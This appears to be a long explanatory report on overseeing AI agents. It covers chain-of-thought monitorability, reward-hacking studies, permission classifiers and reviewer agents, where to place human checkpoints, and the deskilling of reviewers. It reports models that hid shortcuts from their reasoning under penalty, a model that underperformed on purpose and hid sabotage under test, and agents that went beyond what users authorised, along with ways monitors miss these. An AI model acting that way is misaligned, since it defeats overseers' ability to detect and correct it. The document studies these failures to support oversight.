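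A high score on the hint test doesn't show that the reasoning can be believed either, because the test covers only the first of three ways that Davies and Bearman say reasoning can mislead. First, a model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Second, it may need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words don't describe that computation. To test for this, researchers alter or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether performance changes as expected. Third, a model may encode information in its choice of words. If it does worse when the text is reworded without changing the apparent meaning, the original wording carried hidden information.

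Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers publishes a full set of these tests. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it audits its models, although less in the more powerful ones.

### The Gemini training run

In Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

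During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of hacks in which the model didn't mention the shortcut rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

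The number of hacks had probably grown by about a quarter, but a developer who watched only the wording would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. With a 26% rise, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty made the model discuss hacking less openly. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made the model hack more, which could have happened anyway as the model learned what earned a high score. The run was also small and wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to other training.

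### Why pressure changes the words first

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward of R, mentioning it brings a penalty of P, and leaving it out of the reasoning costs c, because the model can't work out the details in writing. Compared with honest work, which earns 0, the options pay:

- R − P for an open shortcut
- R − c for a silent shortcut

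With R = 1, P = 2 and c = 0.1, the open shortcut earns −1 and the silent one earns 0.9, so training favours the silent shortcut. A larger penalty wouldn't change that. The penalty would make honest work the best option only if c were greater than R, so that the model couldn't gain from the shortcut without writing about it. A penalty on the agent's actions would apply to both kinds of shortcut, and honest work would be the best option whenever P was greater than R.

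This simple model leaves out how training finds new behaviour. An LLM that rarely takes shortcuts silently may take a long time to learn to do so, and a mild penalty may reduce open shortcuts first. But the simple model does explain why an LLM's words can change more readily than its behaviour, because the LLM usually loses less by dropping a sentence than by giving up the reward.

Anthropic, like Google, has made this kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure can put the same kind of pressure on the reasoning, but how much the reasoning changes depends on what the reward function penalises.

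### Uninformative reasoning without a penalty

Keeping rewards away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it monitorable. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions, without penalising anything in the reasoning. One task set a word limit but rewarded longer answers. Another asked the model to compare two responses that people liked equally, but rewarded it for favouring the one from Gemini. The third asked for correct code but rewarded code that passed only some of the tests.

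The models learned to hack in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for versions trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the first task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

At that rate, clean reasoning is only weak evidence that the agent took no shortcut. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10% of its runs and a monitor reading its reasoning never raises a false alarm. If the monitor misses 11.2% of the shortcuts, a run it has passed still has about a 1.2% chance of containing one. That chance rises to 3.9% if the monitor misses 36.4%, and to 8.4% if it misses 82%, which is only slightly below the 10% chance before anyone read the reasoning.

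Yan and Hewitt partly reversed the damage. They had a language model examine outputs and scores from the first training run and infer what the reward favoured. They then trained the original model again, adding this description to some of its prompts, so that it learned to write about the reward even when the description was absent. The monitor then flagged 85% of the hacks, but it also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on the comparison task. The models still hacked 79% of the time, so the method mostly made the hacking visible without preventing it.

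This version also needed a second training run. Producing readable reasoning therefore took more training, but the extra run was needed because of a faulty reward.

### Does readable work lower accuracy?

Experiments with maths problems gave an early reason to expect a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model.

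The researchers then trained one model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. A second version of the solver wrote wrong solutions meant to fool the checker, which forced the checker to improve. The resulting solutions were also easier for people to check, but accuracy rose less than it did when correctness was the only goal. The experiment showed this trade-off for finished solutions to school maths problems. A model could in principle reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate, clear solution, but a reviewer would then have the problem of relying on an explanation written afterwards.

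Longer written reasoning can help with both accuracy and checking. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. They also found that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which would have similar capability and be easier to monitor. This takes more computing power for each task but doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

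Whether readable reasoning is worth the extra computing depends on the cost of errors. At the earlier prices, catching an error saves $170. If an agent fails 5% of its tasks and readable reasoning raises the catch rate from 60% to 95%, as it did for the faked test passes, the reasoning saves about $3 per task. The extra computing would pay for itself if it cost less than that. For an agent that fails 1% of its tasks, the saving is about 60 cents.

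Among the open models in Young's study, the more accurate ones tended to acknowledge the hint more often. The six most accurate acknowledged it in an average of 78% of cases, compared with 60% for the other six, and the correlation between accuracy and acknowledgement was about 0.7. With only 12 models from different developers, this doesn't show that accuracy improves disclosure, but it is evidence against a general rule that more accurate models disclose less. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) goes further and describes monitorability as something that can emerge spontaneously from training on automatically checked answers.

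### Stronger models that are harder to monitor

The most important contrary evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as more capable and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the drop.

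When OpenAI's testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage. Gizmodo quotes an evaluation in which just telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes in ordinary text and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

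Better behaviour may offset some of this loss. OpenAI reports a test in which models facing a difficult or impossible task could go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The newer model also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This second result is harder to interpret, because a model could also receive fewer flags if its misbehaviour were harder to see.

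None of this shows that GPT-6 Astra had to become less readable to improve. Its architecture may be part of the explanation. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that the model passes information repeatedly through the same layers, which would let it do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not confirmed those reports, but it does say that the model can complete many more tasks without written reasoning.

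Google says Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than Google's past models, though its reasoning remains legible. After adjusting for length, Google found that the model could control its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro could. This is only partly reassuring because, as Cheng points out, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model.

A model can have a different architecture and still be as easy to monitor. DiffusionGemma drafts whole blocks of text and refines them, whereas the ordinary Gemma model writes one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found the two about equally easy to monitor, even though DiffusionGemma reasoned less on every test. According to the paper, however, DiffusionGemma still wrote its blocks in sequence on these tests, and it probably does some reasoning that nobody can see.

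### When the trade-off is real

Developers face a trade-off when a model could do better, or do the same work more cheaply, by reasoning internally. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that models which reason in streams of numbers limit what people can see, even if no training pressure encourages concealment. Requiring such a model to write out its reasoning could make it slower or less capable. The developer has to decide how much performance to give up, and may lose customers to competitors that don't make the same choice. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish comparable measures of monitorability, partly so that each can see whether the others are giving up performance too. But OpenAI published the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway, which suggests that disclosure alone may not be enough.

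Much of the other loss in readability comes from avoidable decisions. Penalising Gemini for writing about shortcuts made its reasoning less informative without stopping the shortcuts. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, rewarding the wrong result made the models less accurate and harder to monitor, so fixing the reward would improve both. Some final answers also leave out an influence that the model has already described in its reasoning. Including it would take a few more words and wouldn't require the model to solve the problem differently.

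The action log largely avoids the trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Software can record every tool call without changing how the model reasons, and because the agent doesn't write the log, training can't make it leave a call out.

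## At which points should a working system involve a person?

Whether a person can prevent an agent's error depends on when they get involved. An action log can show them exactly what the agent did, but by the time they read it, the agent may already have sent a payment or deleted files. A person can agree on the plan before work starts, approve every action, approve only the risky actions, or review the result.

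### The four placements

| Placement | What the person can see | Errors they can still stop | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the plan | The intended steps, before any work | Misunderstood goals, missing requirements, unwanted steps | Usually one per task, plus any revisions |
| Approving each action | One command or click at a time | Any harmful action, if the prompt reveals the harm | Dozens or hundreds a day |
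| Approving only risky actions | The actions that a rule or model has flagged | Harmful actions, unless the filter misses them | Few, depending on the filter |
| Reviewing the result | The finished work, and the log if they open it | Anything they can still undo or withhold | One per task |

In the flight rebooking, a customer who reads "keep the business cabin" in the plan can correct it before the agent does anything. But the plan can't include the flight number, because the agent hasn't searched yet. If the agent later picks the wrong flight, the customer could catch the mistake when prompted before the booking changes. They could also catch it in the confirmation afterwards, but by then the right flight may be full.

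Some errors show up in neither the plan nor the result. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on its own work. One agent was supposed to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The researchers found the error only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

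Examining the whole process takes a lot of effort. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A well-chosen checkpoint can take much less effort. When an agent in the same laboratory had to classify leg movements, a researcher who knew that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate could easily tell from one graph whether the agent was using the right data.

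### Editing the plan and checking the actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement in planning and in execution separately. In the study, 248 people recruited online used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. They were split into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither.

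The table shows the percentage of tasks with a correct result, for three of the tasks and for all six together.

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Changing an alarm | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| A trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| All six tasks | Three flawed, three correct | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

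The overall differences were not statistically significant because involving people had different effects in different tasks. In the currency task, the plan put both trades into one step, and the agent carried out only one. Only people who could edit the plan could fix this, and few did. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so checking its actions helped. In the alarm task, the agent nearly always succeeded alone, and editing the plan mostly introduced errors.

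All three correct plans had the highest possible quality score, so edits could only lower it. Reviewers of a very accurate agent have the same problem, because there are few errors to fix and many correct answers that a change could make wrong. Even when the plan had the top score, though, the agent got about a third of the tasks wrong, mainly because it entered the wrong details or failed to produce a valid action.

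Involvement didn't improve people's judgement of when to trust the agent. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted any other plan. By this measure, about 50% of judgements were calibrated in every group. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, 81% to 97% of participants trusted each correct plan, but only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed one. They were right about half the time because they trusted most plans and half the plans were correct. Trust in the results of execution was calibrated 64% to 66% of the time in all four groups. Involvement also increased participants' workload and made them less confident.

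He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. The overall success rates give this little support, at 53% when participants only checked actions and 54% when they weren't involved at all. The model is also old, and the flaw in the currency plan depended on the study software's rule of turning each step into a single action. Participants couldn't return to the plan once execution had started, so anyone who noticed the missing trade then couldn't add it. The tasks also weren't their own, and they received a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result.

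### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In Anthropic's figures above, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts. This may be because people read plans but approve commands without reading them, as many of the 1,053 testers seem to have done.

But a plan also contains more decisions than a command. If each decision independently had a 3% chance of being unwanted, a plan with 16 decisions would have a 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, chance of containing at least one unwanted decision. The whole gap could therefore appear even if users paid equal attention to plans and commands. Both explanations probably contribute, but we can't tell from the two rejection rates how much each matters.

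Plans are also easier to judge than commands because they describe in ordinary language what the agent will do to the user's own project. Judging a command may require technical knowledge. Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than rejecting a command, because the agent hasn't built anything yet.

The contrast with participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study suggests that people reject plans largely because of their own preferences. Those participants had fixed instructions and no project of their own, so they had little reason to object to a plan unless it was wrong. A developer may reject a sound plan because a colleague is about to replace the file the agent would edit. Agreeing on a plan is therefore a good way to find out what the user wants, but less reliable for finding faults in the plan. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have failed.

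### Decision points in economic research

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested human involvement at three decision points in research that AI agents carried out using economic and health data. A human investigator chose the research question, reviewed the method for establishing cause and effect, and decided whether to publish.

The experiment had 280 research runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 100 of them, the model worked without human decisions and wrote its own code for processing data and estimating effects. Of these, 72% had a critical failure, such as invented references or a question that the data couldn't answer. Another 100 runs had the three decision points and used fixed, predictable code for the data and statistics. Of these, 16% had a critical failure.

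Because the two versions differed in both respects, the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the human decisions. The remaining 80 runs separated the two changes, with 20 runs for each combination. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed.

| Code for data and statistics | With human decision points | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20 | 35 |
| Written by the model | 45 | 70 |

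Adding the decision points reduced failures from 21 in 40 runs to 13 in 40, a difference that could be due to chance. Fixing the code reduced them from 23 in 40 to 11 in 40. Both changes probably helped, but fixing the code seems to have helped at least as much as adding the human decisions.

The scoring also favours the decision points. If the investigator refused to publish a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success, because the system had contained the error. A system that refused every study would therefore have a failure rate of zero. In the main experiment, 35 of the 100 runs with decision points lacked a credible method, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 of the 35 were not counted, presumably because the investigator had stopped them. The share of runs with a credible method is a fairer comparison, and it still rose from 31% to 65%.

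Three human experts graded the output without knowing which version had produced it, but the paper doesn't make clear how much people did at the decision points. It attributes the publication decisions to a "human PI" (principal investigator) but doesn't report who this was, whether there was more than one, or how long the decisions took. It also mentions "gate-specific approval agents" without specifying how much of the work software did. The 140 runs with decision points would have required up to 420 decisions. If a researcher made all of them carefully, their time probably cost far more than the model fees, which were $0.80 to $1.50 per run.

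One of the runs shows why agreeing on the plan may not be enough. The agent proposed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, by comparing rural and urban residents. The question seemed reasonable, so it passed the first decision point. A standard statistical check showed that the two groups had been changing differently before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate the scheme's effect. The AI reviewers at first played this down, and the investigator eventually refused to publish. Nobody could have seen this result in the plan, but the final review was early enough because it came before publication.

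Another system, *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), helps researchers develop economic theory and schedules six human reviews. Only one is a hard stop tied to a substantive modelling choice, where the researcher must choose the equilibrium concept, which defines what counts as a stable outcome in the model. Stopping there is sensible because the choice depends on the researcher's purpose and everything afterwards builds on it. When an automatic check finds a problem elsewhere, the system pauses and reports how serious the problem is and which stage to return to. The researcher can go back, edit the work, end the run, or override the check with a written justification.

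### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Auto mode, which became the default on most plans in August 2026, moves most of these decisions to software. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it treats actions in three ways:

- Reading and searching go ahead without a check, as do specific actions the user has already allowed.
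- Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control, which records every change.
- Shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier, which is itself a language model.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker could have hidden instructions in them. The drawback is that the classifier may lack relevant facts. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether that job belongs to the user.

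When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. It can also ask the user directly. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode returns control to the user, who approves actions by hand. If no user is present, the run ends. The user therefore isn't consulted about most dangerous actions and gets involved mainly when the agent can't find an acceptable way forward.

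In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. False blocks do little harm because the agent usually tries another approach, but a single missed action could destroy someone's work.

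In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, Claude Code's checker missed 54% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission.

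Agents did much better when the request stated their limits. Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying, for example, that the agent could delete only the user's own files, and none of the three coding agents they tested proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The added limits were complete because they came from the answer key, whereas a real user may forget one. Still, the result suggests that agreeing on an agent's limits before it starts can prevent errors that a later check would miss.

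The figures from real use are less informative. Among the flagged sessions mentioned earlier, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic drew these sessions only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

The flagged sessions weren't a random sample, so the percentages don't show how often either mode causes harm. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

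### Other ways to choose which actions need approval

*Magentic-UI* and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also let routine actions through, but they draw the line in different places.

| System | Goes ahead without a check | Who decides about other actions | When the user gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | Actions that developers have labelled "never irreversible", such as scrolling | The user, or a model if the action might be irreversible | Before every "always irreversible" action, such as uploading a file, and whenever the model asks for approval |
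| Claude Code's auto mode | Reading, searching and edits inside the project | A classifier | After repeated blocks, or when the agent asks |
| Codex's Auto-review | Actions inside a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the internet | A separate reviewer agent | When the agent can't find a safer approach after a denial |

In Magentic-UI, the model decides only whether to interrupt the user, who then decides whether the action goes ahead. In Codex, the reviewer agent can approve an action that the user never sees. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent still needs approval for the same actions as before.

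Using a reviewer agent instead of manual approval greatly reduces interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the reviewer agent approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the acting agent found a safer approach, so only three actions led to a question for the user.

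The reviewer agent also denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it, and that it never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox. An agent could still delete files there that the user needs.

Sorting actions by type has a different weakness, because the same type of action can be harmless or irreversible. A click might turn a page or buy a ticket, so Magentic-UI has a "maybe irreversible" category and a model to judge the actions in it. Even a command that discards unsaved changes does no harm if there are none, so Anthropic now gives its classifier the state of the project before such commands.

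### Reversibility, stakes and ease of judgement

None of these studies compares all four placements using the same agent and tasks. A rule for choosing a placement can still combine the consequences of errors with the evidence on what people notice.

Reversibility determines whether to check before or after an action. Suppose both checks cost the same, and that a check before the action catches a share d_b of errors while a check afterwards catches a share d_a. As before, L is the cost of an uncaught error and f is the cost of repairing one, which here includes any damage that can't be undone. Catching an error beforehand saves L, but catching it afterwards saves only L − f. Checking first is therefore better when

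d_b·L > d_a·(L − f), or equivalently f/L > 1 − d_b/d_a.

If people catch 50% of errors beforehand and 70% afterwards, when they can see the finished result, checking first is better if more than 29% of the damage would remain after a repair (the threshold is 1 − 0.5/0.7). If the bank can't recover a payment, f equals L, so a later check prevents none of the loss. If version control can reverse an edit in seconds, f is close to zero, and the person should usually review the result. Checking every action beforehand interrupts the person many more times than one review at the end, which raises the threshold.

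Under the break-even rule for a single review, the stakes determine whether either check is worth doing. How easily the checker can judge an action determines how many errors the check will catch, and therefore who should do it. Users are good at judging a recipient, a price or whether a file belongs to them, but much worse at spotting one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones, where an automatic check is likely to do better.

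| Situation | Where to involve a person |
|---|---|
| The right choice depends on what the user wants | Before work starts, or as soon as the choice becomes clear |
| The action is easy to undo | When reviewing the result |
| The action is hard to undo, costly if wrong and easy to judge | Immediately before the action |
| The action is hard to undo but little is at stake | Only if an automatic check can't resolve it |
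| The action is hard to undo, costly if wrong and hard to judge | Not through an ordinary prompt; make it reversible, forbid it or send it to an expert |

The last situation is the most dangerous, because an approval prompt makes a person appear to be in control when they can't assess the risk. A script that restructures a customer database is one example. Its effects are easier to judge than the script itself, so the agent could first run it on a copy and let an engineer inspect the outcome before it affects customers. YoloFS, a file system tested in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), takes a similar approach. It lets commands run but holds the agent's changes in a temporary state, where they can be inspected and reversed.

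Nobody can take back information once it has left the computer. Anthropic therefore has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or passwords to outsiders. Auto mode never approves these actions, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

People can also make the final review easier by agreeing at the start on what counts as success. Claude Code can check automatically whether the agent has reached a goal, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), this check uses only what appears in the conversation. "All tests pass" is a good goal because the agent can run the tests and show the results, whereas it could satisfy "finish the project" just by claiming to have finished. A specific goal helps a human reviewer for the same reason.

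Under this rule, the flight rebooking agent asks the customer about the cabin before it searches and asks for approval before it changes the booking. The approval request should show the old and new flights, the cabin, the price and any fee. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, the customer can still catch a mistake in the confirmation, so the agent could reasonably skip the approval for a cheap ticket.

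## Can people remain able to oversee agents, and what does the law expect of them?

A well-placed checkpoint is useful only if the person there can judge what the agent has done. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because working with agents gradually wears down the abilities people need to judge the agents' work.

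Part of the problem is how developers design agents. While trying to finish a job, a user must also assess each step the agent takes, foresee its consequences and remember earlier steps. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues think people cope by making quick, habitual judgements, and then find it hard to switch to careful analysis when something unusual comes up.

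People who hand work to an agent get less practice at it, so over time they may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Developers could make this worse by training models on users' approvals. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well, and the approval counts as a success, later models will learn to write plans that are easy to skim. This would be a form of reward hacking, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a possibility but haven't measured.

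### Bainbridge's control room

The concern is more than 40 years old. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered industrial plants and aircraft that mostly run automatically but have an operator on hand for emergencies. The operator has to watch the system and take over if it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

Even a highly motivated person loses concentration within about half an hour when watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and an emergency demands more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to find out.

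Bainbridge also warned that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. A senior programmer who reviews an agent's code today resembles the first generation, while a graduate whose first job is reviewing agents' code would resemble their successors.

The comparison with pilots is limited because a user can usually pause a coding agent and spend an hour working out what it did, while a pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air to think. For most agents, it matters less if users lose quick reactions than if they lose the knowledge to recognise bad work.

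### Have experts lost skill?

To test for lost skill, researchers must take people who were already good at a task and compare their unaided work before and after they used AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

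The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

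AI may not have caused all of the decline. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested the increased workload as a possible explanation. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it, so either relying on the AI also harmed the examinations it assisted, or something else had changed.

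Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to find polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less focused and motivated when working without AI. If so, they lost concentration rather than skill, and might recover it without retraining.

A newer trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

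| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. When they later worked without it, they did neither better nor worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. The AI hadn't improved these doctors' results, so they may never have come to depend on it.

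*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that AI erodes experts' skills is therefore weak so far, at least over a few months. Agents may pose a greater risk, since they do the whole task instead of marking a screen. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is plenty of time for habits to change.

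### Skill that people never gain

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution.

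Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%. (The paper also gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was largest on debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs for finding an agent's errors. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. People without it ran into more errors and resolved them on their own, which probably taught them how the library worked.

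No participant had the skill before this trial, so none could lose it. Results within the AI group also varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| The person asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| It repeatedly fixed or checked the person's code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
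| The person asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| It wrote code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| It wrote the code, then the person asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may have been keener to learn. But two larger trials cited in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) fit the pattern. In one, about 1,000 school students did 48% better on maths practice with a GPT-4 tutor, then 17% worse than students who had practised without AI on an exam that didn't allow it. In the other, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI commented on their attempts, and improved by almost one standard deviation. People seem to learn more when they do the work and the AI comments on it.

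Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because a chat user at least has to think about what to ask. Their trial can't confirm this, and it covered only about an hour with one library.

A 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of developers who supervise coding agents is more directly about oversight. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to fix. These findings show poor supervision by skilled people, but don't establish that their skills had declined.

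### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how Claude Code users changed their supervision as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping, typically about 45 seconds.

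Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have moved from approving actions to supervising. The rise in interruptions counts against simple neglect, since people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more often.

However, people also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. If these proportions hold at every level of experience, corrections rose from about 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the increase in automatic approval may just be people finding the setting.

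Supervision also does little against actions that finish almost instantly. The figures suggest that supervision changes as users gain experience. To find out whether it also improves, researchers would have to plant both slow and instant errors in the sessions of new and experienced users.

The pattern may not apply outside software either. Anthropic notes that people can test code and compare versions before release, but checking an agent's work in other fields may take as much expertise as doing the work itself.

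### Keeping reviewers capable

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to make users think at important moments. An agent could ask users to record their own view before it shows its recommendation, or ask what they are assuming when they give an important approval. It could also group related changes into one review and leave mechanical checks to software. Recording a view first might have helped the analysts who mostly adopted an agent's choice of method.

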